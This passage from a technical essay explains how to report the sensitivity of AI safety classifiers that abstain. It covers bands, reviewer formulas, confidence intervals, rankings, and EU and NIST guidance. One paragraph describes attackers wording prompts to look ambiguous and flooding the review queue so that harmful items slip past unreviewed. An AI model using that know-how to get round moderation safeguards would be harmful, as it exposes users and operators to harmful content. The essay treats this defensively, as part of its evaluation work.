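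Reviewers can do better by starting with the riskiest cases. If all 16 cases they had time to review were harmful, sensitivity would reach 81.4%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of reviews, it is best to choose the cases where review reduces expected loss the most. Each further review then reduces expected loss by no more than the one before.

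Deciding the leftover cases automatically can add errors. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026) describes a system that sorts detections in wildlife photographs, with people labelling some of the doubtful ones. After 800 reviews, 13.0% of the detections in one collection and 17.6% in another were still undecided. Forcing the system to decide them produced more correct automatic decisions, but it also raised the rate of detections wrongly dismissed as background from 2.3% to 7.3% in the first collection and from 4.1% to 9.2% in the second.

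### From the test set to real traffic

Suppose one item in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and the classifier still abstains on 15% of harmful items and 5% of benign ones. It then abstains on

$$0.001 \times 15\% + 0.999 \times 5\% \approx 5.0\%$$

of traffic, compared with 6.7% of the test set. The makeup of the queue changes much more. Harmful items were 30 of the 80 abstentions in the test set, or 37.5%, but they are only about 0.3% of the live queue. With the same $r$ and $q$, 83% of the reviewer's flags were correct on the test set, and 2.3% would be correct in live use.

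The pooled abstention rate of 6.7% averages the two class rates, weighted by the proportions of harmful and benign items in the test set, so it is wrong for traffic with different proportions. The class rates still apply if the harmful and benign items in that traffic resemble those in the test. They may not, since evaluators often pick borderline benign items on purpose. Almost all traffic is benign, so the overall abstention rate in the logs is nearly equal to the benign rate. An operator can therefore check the benign rate without labels, but can't check the harmful rate this way.

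The two class rates can differ widely. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of referring chest X-rays to a person, using a dataset in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. With a target of referring 10% of all images, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. A reader who took 10% as the width of the sensitivity band would understate it by a factor of about four.

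Attackers can raise the harmful rate by wording prompts to look ambiguous. They can also flood the queue with ambiguous prompts that aren't harmful. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) state in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* that the backlog grows without limit unless cases arrive more slowly than reviewers can process them. Suppose 10,000 items arrive each hour, the classifier abstains on about 500, and each reviewer handles 60 an hour. Keeping up would take at least nine reviewers. If someone added 2,200 ambiguous prompts an hour, those nine could review only one abstention in five. If the rest passed by default, sensitivity would fall from 87.0% to 77.4%.

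A change of setting can do the same without an attacker. Yu and colleagues studied a system that predicts when river water is too warm for salmon and refers cases that look unlike its training data. When they applied it to ten other river stations, it referred every case.

A reviewer may also behave differently when almost everything in the queue is benign. Pesenti and colleagues showed 226 people 150 galaxy images each, all referred by a classifier, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. People who saw a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common kind than people who saw a balanced mix, possibly because a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves. In a safety queue, that would mean more false alarms. Earlier research that they review, in areas such as airport screening and mammography, found instead that people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare.

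Galaxy classification differs from content moderation, so the size of either effect in a safety queue is unknown. But rates measured on a queue that is 37.5% harmful may not hold at 0.3%. The evaluator can test this by adding a few known harmful items to the live queue. Without them, reviewers would need to check about 10,000 items to find 30 harmful ones.

### What the classifier would have answered

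Choe and colleagues call a classifier's forced-answer score its counterfactual score. This score matters if the system falls back on the classifier's hidden best guess when no reviewer responds. One of their examples is a car that asks an inattentive driver to take over. Their method is for outside evaluators, because a developer who can see the classifier's output score for each item can just apply a single cutoff to every item.

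Counterfactual sensitivity is the average of $S$ over all harmful items, where $S$ is 1 if the classifier's verdict, shown or hidden, is "flag", and 0 otherwise. The evaluator sees $S$ only for the items the classifier answered. Two assumptions make it possible to estimate the rest.

The first assumption is that verdicts are missing at random given the input. This means that, for any input, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to whether its hidden verdict would be right. The decided-only figure needs a stronger assumption, because it treats easy and hard harmful items alike. Choe and colleagues prove that the weaker assumption holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because a classifier that has never seen an item's label cannot use the label to decide when to abstain. The assumption can fail if the classifier was trained on the benchmark.

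The other assumption, positivity, is that the classifier has some chance of answering every input. Suppose the example classifier reveals its hidden verdict on a random fifth of its abstentions, including 6 of the 30 harmful ones, and 3 of those 6 verdicts are "flag". Each revealed verdict represents five abstentions, so the evaluator estimates that 15 of the 30 would be flags, which gives a counterfactual sensitivity of 165/200, or 82.5%. With only six verdicts, the estimate is very rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 88%, which is hardly narrower than the band.

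Choe and colleagues use a more efficient estimator, which adds a model of the scores:

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{1-R_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\big(S_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if the classifier abstains on item $i$ and 0 if it answers, $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability of abstaining, and $\hat\mu$ is the score predicted from similar items that the classifier did answer. The second term corrects the prediction wherever a real verdict is available. The main error in the estimate is a product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be good even if both models are mediocre. In 1,000 simulated comparisons of two classifiers, the method's 95% intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the predicted scores alone missed it 91% of the time. Intervals from weighting alone missed it about as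 often as the combined method's but were twice as wide.

Two fixed cutoffs violate positivity because the probability of abstaining is 1 for any score inside the gray zone, which makes the formula divide by zero. The evaluator has no verdicts from the gray zone and is left with only the bounds of 75% and 90%.

The two copies of an image classifier that Choe and colleagues compared also had fixed thresholds, yet the interval for the difference between them correctly included zero. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the copies happening to abstain on similar images and score similarly on them, so the result is not evidence that the method works without positivity.

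They want regulators to make vendors reveal some hidden verdicts because a vendor could otherwise use abstentions to limit its liability. They cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash.

None of this measures how the whole system performs. In the example, the classifier alone would catch 82.5% of harmful items if forced to answer, and the classifier with its reviewer catches 87.0%. Choe and colleagues also suggest a score for the classifier and expert together, but it counts only the expert's improvement over the hidden verdicts. In the example, that score is (150 + 24 − 15)/200, or 79.5%, which is not the share of harmful items caught by either the classifier alone or the classifier with its reviewer. An evaluator who wants the system's sensitivity should use the reviewer formula.

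### Evaluating the reviewer as part of the system

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a framework for evaluating an AI agent together with the people who check its work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply it to audits of hospital records. An agent answers a question such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan, and states its confidence. The system accepts answers above a confidence cutoff and refers the others to a clinician. If it accepts a share $c$ of the answers, a share $a$ of those are correct, and the reviewers get a share $a_h$ of the rest right, the success rate is

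$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

This is the reviewer formula with all classes pooled.

The study ran 16 agents on 750 cases, choosing each cutoff on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. An agent qualified only if its lower confidence bound reached the target. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost tied, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did.

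However, no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed reviewers would succeed on 90% of the referred cases. Without that assumption, their results put Sonnet 5's success rate between 59.0% and 88.6%, a band as wide as the share of cases the model refers. They also warn that the referred cases may be harder than average, which would make 90% optimistic.

Their way of handling the assumption is worth copying. For each agent, they report the lowest reviewer success rate at which it would still qualify. That rate is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which leaves GPT-5.6-Luna almost no margin. They also repeat the analysis with other assumptions over a range of targets. On average, the agents referred 38.9% of cases with perfect reviewers and 76.3% with reviewers who were right 80% of the time. At 80%, the only option in most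 combinations of agent and target was to refer everything.

A single success rate for the reviewer would be misleading in a safety queue. When 0.3% of the queue is harmful, a reviewer who clears everything is right 99.7% of the time but catches none of the harmful items. A safety version of READY would need separate values for $r$ and $q$.

### What review costs, and when it pays

A referral costs the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If an item is harmful with probability $p$ and the reviewer is right with probability $a$ in either class, Yu and colleagues put the cost at

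$$c_{\text{review}} + (1-a)\big(p\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}\big).$$

In their river example, a review costs 1, a false alarm 3 and a miss 100. If a day has a 5% chance of dangerously warm water, passing it automatically has an expected cost of 5. Referring it to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 2.85), or about 1.8. The reviewer is wrong twice as often as the classifier would be, but referral has the lower expected cost because most of the reviewer's mistakes are false alarms.

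Review improves the system's accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the referred cases. In their test, the classifier would have been right on 93.05% of the referred days, slightly more than its 92.7% on all days, so the referred days weren't unusually hard for it. Because the rule weights misses so heavily, it refers many days on which the classifier is probably right.

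Singh and colleagues tested referring cases to a reviewer on 15 datasets, including credit card fraud and mammography, in 3,150 runs. The penalty was 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. When the penalty for a review was 0.5, their method had an average penalty of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a single cutoff tuned to the same penalties. Their method did better only when the reviewer's error rate was below 18%. They assumed that this rate was constant, but acknowledge that real reviewers get tired as the volume rises.

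Their summary of results reports an average cost of only 0.021 for the method, with 71.9% of cases referred. That figure must include almost no cost for reviews, since even 0.1 per review would add 0.072.

The running example shows how much the answer depends on the price of a miss. Per million items of real traffic, with one harmful item in 1,000, the options are:

| Abstentions | Misses | False alarms | Reviews |
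|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All pass | 250 | 29,970 | 0 |
| All reviewed | 130 | 34,965 | 50,100 |
| All flagged | 100 | 79,920 | 0 |

Suppose a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm. Reviewing every abstention is then the best option if a miss is between about 125 and 1,165 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range it is better to let the abstentions through, and above it, to block them all. A missed insult probably falls below the range and missed help with a biological weapon far above it, so an operator may want a different default for each topic and reviewers only for topics within the range.

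## Presenting the band, and what it would change in disclosures

After counting the abstentions, computing the band and testing a reviewer, an evaluator has a dozen or more numbers to report. The table below lists them for the running example, with an invented breakdown of why the classifier abstained.

| | Harmful items | Benign items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Passed | 20 | 920 |
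| Abstained: score in the gray zone | 22 | 44 |
| Abstained: model refused | 5 | 1 |
| Abstained: no usable output | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **1,000** |
| Rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| Band | 75.0–90.0% | 92.0–97.0% |
| Band with 95% sampling error | 68.6–93.4% | 90.2–97.9% |
| Default action | Pass | Pass |
| Measured, all abstentions reviewed | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 81.6–91.0% | 95.2–97.5% |

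The counts matter most, because a reader can recompute the band from them under any convention. The reasons for abstention show what a developer could fix easily. For example, if retries turned the three failed outputs on harmful items into flags, the lower bound on sensitivity would rise to 76.5% without any review.

The default action and the measured result have to come from the deployed system, because testing the classifier alone cannot determine them. The measured result should also reflect how much review the system actually gets. If reviewers see one abstention in five, the operator should report 77.4% here instead of 87.0%.

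A note under the table should state who assigned the labels, how many items had no settled label, and whether the developer chose the cutoffs using separate data. In a system card with little room, the counts and the default action would be enough.

### A row, a sentence or a plot

Researchers who compare many classifiers need one row for each:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abstained (harmful / benign) | Default | With full review |
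|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Running example | 75–90% | 92–97% | 15% / 5% | Pass | 87.0% / 96.5% |

A customer or a journalist is better served by a sentence such as "The classifier blocked 75% of harmful test items and left 15% undecided; undecided items go through unless someone reviews them, and with full review the system blocked 87%." The sentence starts with 75% because that is the share the system blocks if nobody reviews the undecided items. For a system that blocks undecided items by default, it should start with 90% and mention the extra false alarms.

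A plot suits the engineer who sets the cutoffs and the default action. It shows the band as a rectangle on ROC axes, with a filled dot at the corner for the default action and a cross at the measured result. The engineer can see how much review has improved on the default and how much more a perfect reviewer could add.

### More test items shrink only the sampling error

Another 200 harmful items would give slightly different ends for the band. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, estimates how different. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ among $n$ items, its limits are

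$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The band's lower end, 150/200, has a lower limit of 68.6%, and its upper end, 180/200, has an upper limit of 93.4%. The combined range of 68.6–93.4% is about 25 points wide. Abstentions account for 15 of those points and sampling error for the other 10.

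If the test set grows and the classifier behaves the same way, only the second part shrinks:

| Harmful items | Band | Band with 95% sampling error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 75–90% | 68.6–93.4% |
| 2,000 | 75–90% | 73.1–91.2% |
| 20,000 | 75–90% | 74.4–90.4% |

A confidence interval around the decided-only figure doesn't account for abstentions. For 150 flags among 170 decided items, the Wilson interval runs from 82.5% to 92.3%. Reporting "88.2% (95% CI 82.5–92.3%)" would look careful, yet a system that lets through the items it abstains on catches 75%, well below that interval. A larger test set would make the interval narrower and more misleading.

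### A narrower interval for the true value

The range of 68.6–93.4% is meant to contain the whole band. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that an interval can be narrower if it only has to contain the true value, here the sensitivity of the finished system. When the band is wide, the true value can be close to at most one of its ends, so in practice the interval can miss it on only one side. An evaluator can then allow a 5% risk of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which lowers $z$ from 1.96 to 1.645. With Wilson limits, the example's range becomes 69.7–93.0%, about 1.5 percentage points narrower.

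This shortcut fails when abstentions are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 150 of 200 harmful items and passes the other 50. The usual 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 12.0 points wide. If the classifier abstained on one of the 50 and the evaluator switched the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645, the interval would shrink to 10.5 points, so abstaining could make the estimate look more precise.

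Imbens and Manski fix this by letting the multiplier $C$ depend on the width of the band, $\Delta$. For 95% confidence it solves

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $N$ is the number of harmful items and $\sigma$ is the larger of the standard deviations at the band's two ends. With no abstentions, $C$ is 1.96. With one abstention in 200 it is about 1.88, and the interval is again about 12 points wide. For the running example, the fraction inside the brackets is about 4.9, so the first term is practically 1 and $C$ is 1.645.

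Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general form of this result assumes the data determine the band's width unusually precisely when the band is narrow, which Imbens and Manski had not noticed. The assumption holds here because an abstention rate of $\Delta$ has a sampling variance of $\Delta(1-\Delta)/N$, which goes to zero as the rate does.

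The choice between the two intervals depends on who will use the classifier. An operator with one system and one way of settling abstentions has one true sensitivity, so the narrower interval is appropriate. A company that sells a guard model to hundreds of customers should report the interval for the whole band, because each customer settles abstentions differently and there is no single true sensitivity. Neither interval corrects for a test set that differs from real traffic.

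### Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart

The word "band" already has another meaning in this field, where an ROC confidence band is a region around the curve that represents sampling error. *ROC Confidence Bands* (Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, 2005) describes one method that draws a rectangle around each point of the curve. At the 95% setting, the rectangle extends $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction, where $n$ is the number of items in the relevant class. With 200 harmful and 1,000 benign items, this confidence rectangle is about 19 points high and 9 wide. The abstention rectangle is 15 points high and 5 wide, so the two look much the same on a plot. Using four times as many test items would halve the height and width of the confidence rectangle but wouldn't change the abstention rectangle.

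Confidence bands can also misstate sampling error itself. Macskassy and colleagues tested three methods from medical statistics, measuring how often the bands contained the whole ROC curve from another test set of the same size. None had the right coverage, even on simulated scores from a simple known distribution.

A poor classifier can also have a narrow confidence band. In *Classification Uncertainty Quantification*, Zheng, Yang and Song trained three classifiers on simulated data, two of which lacked an important input. Their AUCs were 0.907, 0.877 and 0.743. Bootstrapping, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the test items, gave all three very narrow bands because it doesn't account for errors made in training. It also wouldn't account for abstentions if the evaluator had dropped them beforehand.

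Parmigiani warns that showing both the bounds and the uncertainty about them "could be challenging". On a single axis it is manageable if the two look different. In this sketch the double line is the band, the single lines are sampling error, and "o" marks the measured result:

```
Sensitivity (%)     65   70   75   80   85   90   95
Classifier alone        |-----[==============]--|
With full review                     |----o---|
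```

On ROC axes, it is safer to draw only the band's outline and give the sampling error in the caption. Two nested shaded areas would look like two levels of confidence, as if the inner one were more probable. The caption should also name the cause of each range ("undecided cases", "sampling error"), because "uncertainty" could mean either.

### What a risk–coverage curve hides

Machine-learning papers usually present abstention with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of items the classifier gives a verdict on, and risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. As a classifier abstains more, coverage falls, and risk should fall too.

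*CorrectGuard* uses risk-coverage curves for guard models whose operators can't inspect users' prompts for privacy reasons. A second model predicts whether each verdict is correct. The researchers sort the verdicts by this model's score, from highest to lowest, and recalculate the risk as they add each verdict. The average of these risks is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

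They tested three guard models on 13 datasets, always scoring a dataset that the second model had not trained on. With verdicts in random order, the AURC equals the guard model's overall error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44. The best rankings lowered the AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22. If an operator accepts an error rate of 15%, the system can keep 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts, depending on the guard model. At 10%, it can keep 23.8% to 36.1%.

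The second model ranks verdicts much better than it estimates their accuracy. Even in the best case, its stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. An operator can use the scores to decide which verdicts to send elsewhere, but not to estimate the guard model's accuracy on live traffic.

A more basic limitation is that the curves combine harmful and benign items. Averaged over the datasets, the three guard models missed between 46% and 59% of harmful items and flagged between 6% and 10% of benign ones. At a risk of 10%, the same point on the curve could mean that the remaining verdicts are mostly correct flags, in which case the system would still catch much of what it caught before, or that they are mostly correct passes, in which case it would abstain on almost every harmful item.

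The running example shows how much can hide behind one such point. Compare it with a second invented classifier on the same test set:

| | Running example | Second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful: flagged / passed / abstained | 150 / 20 / 30 | 150 / 50 / 0 |
| Benign: flagged / passed / abstained | 30 / 920 / 50 | 0 / 920 / 80 |
| Coverage | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Risk | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity band | 75–90% | 75% |
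| Specificity band | 92–97% | 92–100% |

Each classifier decides 1,120 of the 1,200 items and gets 50 of them wrong. But the second one's errors are all harmful items that it passed, so no reviewer will see them. None of the items it abstains on are harmful, so reviewing them can only reduce false alarms. A safety team with good reviewers should choose the running example, which reaches a sensitivity of 87.0% with full review, but they couldn't tell this from a risk–coverage curve.

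Plotting one curve for each class solves this. Among harmful items, the running example has a coverage of 85% and a risk of 11.8% (20 misses in 170 decisions), while the second classifier has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 25%. Readers can recover each classifier's sensitivity band from these two figures, because coverage is one minus the abstention rate and risk is one minus the decided-only sensitivity.

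Another drawback of the AURC is that it averages over every level of coverage, including levels no operator would use. In the *CorrectGuard* tests, the method with the best AURC for one guard model did comparatively badly on the strongest guard model, and the researchers warn against relying on AURC alone.

### Pass marks

Suppose a company's policy requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The decided-only figure of 88.2% meets this requirement, but the band runs from 75% to 90%, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the classifier passes. When sensitivity is reported as a band, a classifier passes if the lower bound meets the requirement and fails if the upper bound falls short. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

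| Required sensitivity | Decided-only figure (88.2%) | Band (75–90%) | Band with sampling error (68.6–93.4%) |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 65% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | Pass | Pass | Open |
| 85% | Pass | Open | Open |
| 92% | Fail | Fail | Open |
| 95% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The company needs more test items to settle the "open" result at 70%, because the band itself meets the requirement. No number of test items will settle the two "open" results at 85% while the abstentions remain unresolved.

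Specifying a default action for abstentions would settle whether the system meets the 85% sensitivity threshold. If the system blocks every abstention, its sensitivity is 90.0% (Wilson interval 85.1–93.4%), so even the lower bound is just above the threshold, but its specificity drops to 92%. If the system passes every abstention, its sensitivity is 75% and it fails.

Even with review, the results don't establish that the system meets the 85% requirement. Its measured sensitivity is 87.0%, but the confidence interval starts at 81.6%. To show with 95% confidence that such a system exceeds 85%, the company would need the same sensitivity on more than 1,200 harmful items, about six times as many as it has. This is an ordinary sampling problem that becomes visible only after someone has dealt with the abstentions.

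A requirement should therefore state which figure must meet the threshold. "Sensitivity of at least 85%, counting abstentions according to the default action" is testable, whereas "recall of at least 85%" lets developers leave abstentions out of the calculation.

### Rankings

Decided-only figures can also put two classifiers in the wrong order. Here is the running example beside an invented rival, on the same 200 harmful items:

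| | Flagged | Passed | Abstained | Decided-only sensitivity | Band |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example | 150 | 20 | 30 | 88.2% | 75–90% |
| Rival | 160 | 32 | 8 | 83.3% | 80–84% |

The running example leads its rival by almost five points on the decided-only figure. But the rival leads by 80% to 75% if the system passes abstentions, while the running example leads by 90% to 84% if the system blocks them. To rank the two, a leaderboard has to pick a default action first and apply it to every classifier and every test set. Qwen3Guard's published average doesn't do this, because it takes the better of two modes on each benchmark.

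Two classifiers can sometimes be ranked even when their bands overlap, because they may have abstained on some of the same items. Suppose the running example also abstains on all eight items that the rival left open, and the same reviewer settles both systems' abstentions. Each shared item then gets the same final verdict in both systems and cancels out of the comparison. Only the running example's other 22 abstentions matter, so it could be anywhere from 5 points worse than the rival to 6 points better. Subtracting one band from the other gives a wider range, from 9 points worse to 10 points better, because it treats the two sets of abstentions as unrelated.

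In the extreme case, where two versions abstain on the same items, pairing settles which has the higher sensitivity on the test set. Say a new version of the running example flags 155 harmful items, passes 15 and abstains on the same 30 as before. Its band of 77.5–92.5% overlaps most of the old one, but its sensitivity is 2.5 points higher whatever the reviewer decides about those 30 items.

Sampling error could explain those 2.5 points, so they may not hold up on new items. It is harder to rule out when the two versions disagree more often. If the new version flags five items that the old one passed and loses none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. If it flags 12 that the old one passed but misses seven that the old one flagged, the net gain is still five, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Developers can report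 these disagreements with two extra numbers, the count of items gained and the count lost.

The cancellation depends on reviewers giving an item the same verdict whichever classifier referred it. Their verdicts may differ if they see the classifier's score or explanation.

### What the EU's code asks for

The main European text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

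Signatories commit to writing a safety framework that states their criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards they would need at each level of risk. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work. A developer could include a required sensitivity among its criteria, and would then have to decide whether the lower bound, the measured result or the decided-only figure must meet it.

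The code's demands on evaluations are general. Its third appendix requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as a footnote in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It also requires developers to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, using methods that match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

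None of these requirements specifies how to count an abstention, but an evaluator could use them to argue for reporting the counts. Another laboratory can't reproduce a sensitivity if it doesn't know which items the first laboratory dropped. External validity, or whether a result also holds outside the test, depends on the default action for a safety classifier. The argument is weaker for routine checks between major assessments, because the code exempts those "lighter-touch" evaluations from the appendix.

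Signatories to the code report their measures to the EU's AI Office, which must treat the information as confidential. A developer that won't publish its abstention counts for fear of helping attackers could therefore still give them to the office.

### What NIST and its partners ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a three-part draft on testing language models, with one part on analysing and reporting results. A companion NIST report applies a statistical model to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks to measure the uncertainty of such scores more precisely.

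The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, built on the NIST draft in July 2026. It asks evaluators to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. All three measure sampling error, so an evaluator could follow this advice exactly and still publish the 82.5–92.3% interval around the decided-only figure.

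The guidance's advice on debugging is more relevant to abstentions. It recommends that evaluators read transcripts for formatting errors and subtle refusals, sort the failures into categories, track them across runs, and keep the logs of any AI judge. An evaluator who did this would have nearly everything needed for the abstention rows of the reporting table, and would only have to split the counts by class and print them.

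However, the network's document mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. Its advice on missing answers therefore applies only by analogy to safeguard tests, where missing answers matter most.

NIST's draft templates for public AI documentation do not cover safeguards either. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes components such as guardrail classifiers that check its output. Including them would mean documenting whole systems, and Amironesei and Dunietz found too little literature on that to standardise it. They invited suggestions for widening the scope.

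The templates would cover a guard model that a developer releases separately, because it is still an AI model. They would not cover the cutoffs, the default action or the reviewers, which belong to the system around the model and determine where in the band a deployed classifier falls.

Medical researchers have had a rule on this for longer, in STARD's item on indeterminate results. A similar one-sentence rule for AI safety could require evaluators to report how many harmful and how many benign items the classifier abstained on, and what the system does with those items. This would take evaluators little extra work, as they already have the counts.

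### What reporting a band costs

Many readers will take a band such as 75–90% for a confidence interval and assume that the true value is probably near the middle. The counts don't support that, and in a system without review the true value is at one end. Others will take a wide band as a sign of a poor classifier, although it may be wide only because the developer deliberately sends doubtful cases to people. A band should rarely appear without the default action and the measured result, which help prevent both mistakes.

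Bands could also discourage useful abstention. If customers compare lower bounds, a developer can raise its own by making the classifier answer every time. In the running example, the forced-answer estimate of 82.5% is above the lower bound of 75% but below the 87.0% with full review. A ranking by lower bound would therefore favour the forced-answer version, even though it misses more than the abstaining version with full review. Ranking complete systems avoids this, but only for developers who have measured their reviewers' performance, which smaller developers may not be able to afford.

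If only a couple of outputs in thousands are unreadable, as in Hu's tests, the band is hardly worth printing and a sentence with the count is enough. A report with dozens of harm categories would also be hard to read with two ranges for each. Such a report could give the counts in an appendix and show bands only for the categories where they are wider than a percentage point or two.

The band matters least where the default action is fixed and nobody reviews the abstentions. If an operator's system passes every input on which the classifier abstains, its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 97%, and printing "75–90%" would overstate its sensitivity. The counts are still useful to a customer who buys the same classifier and can choose a different default.
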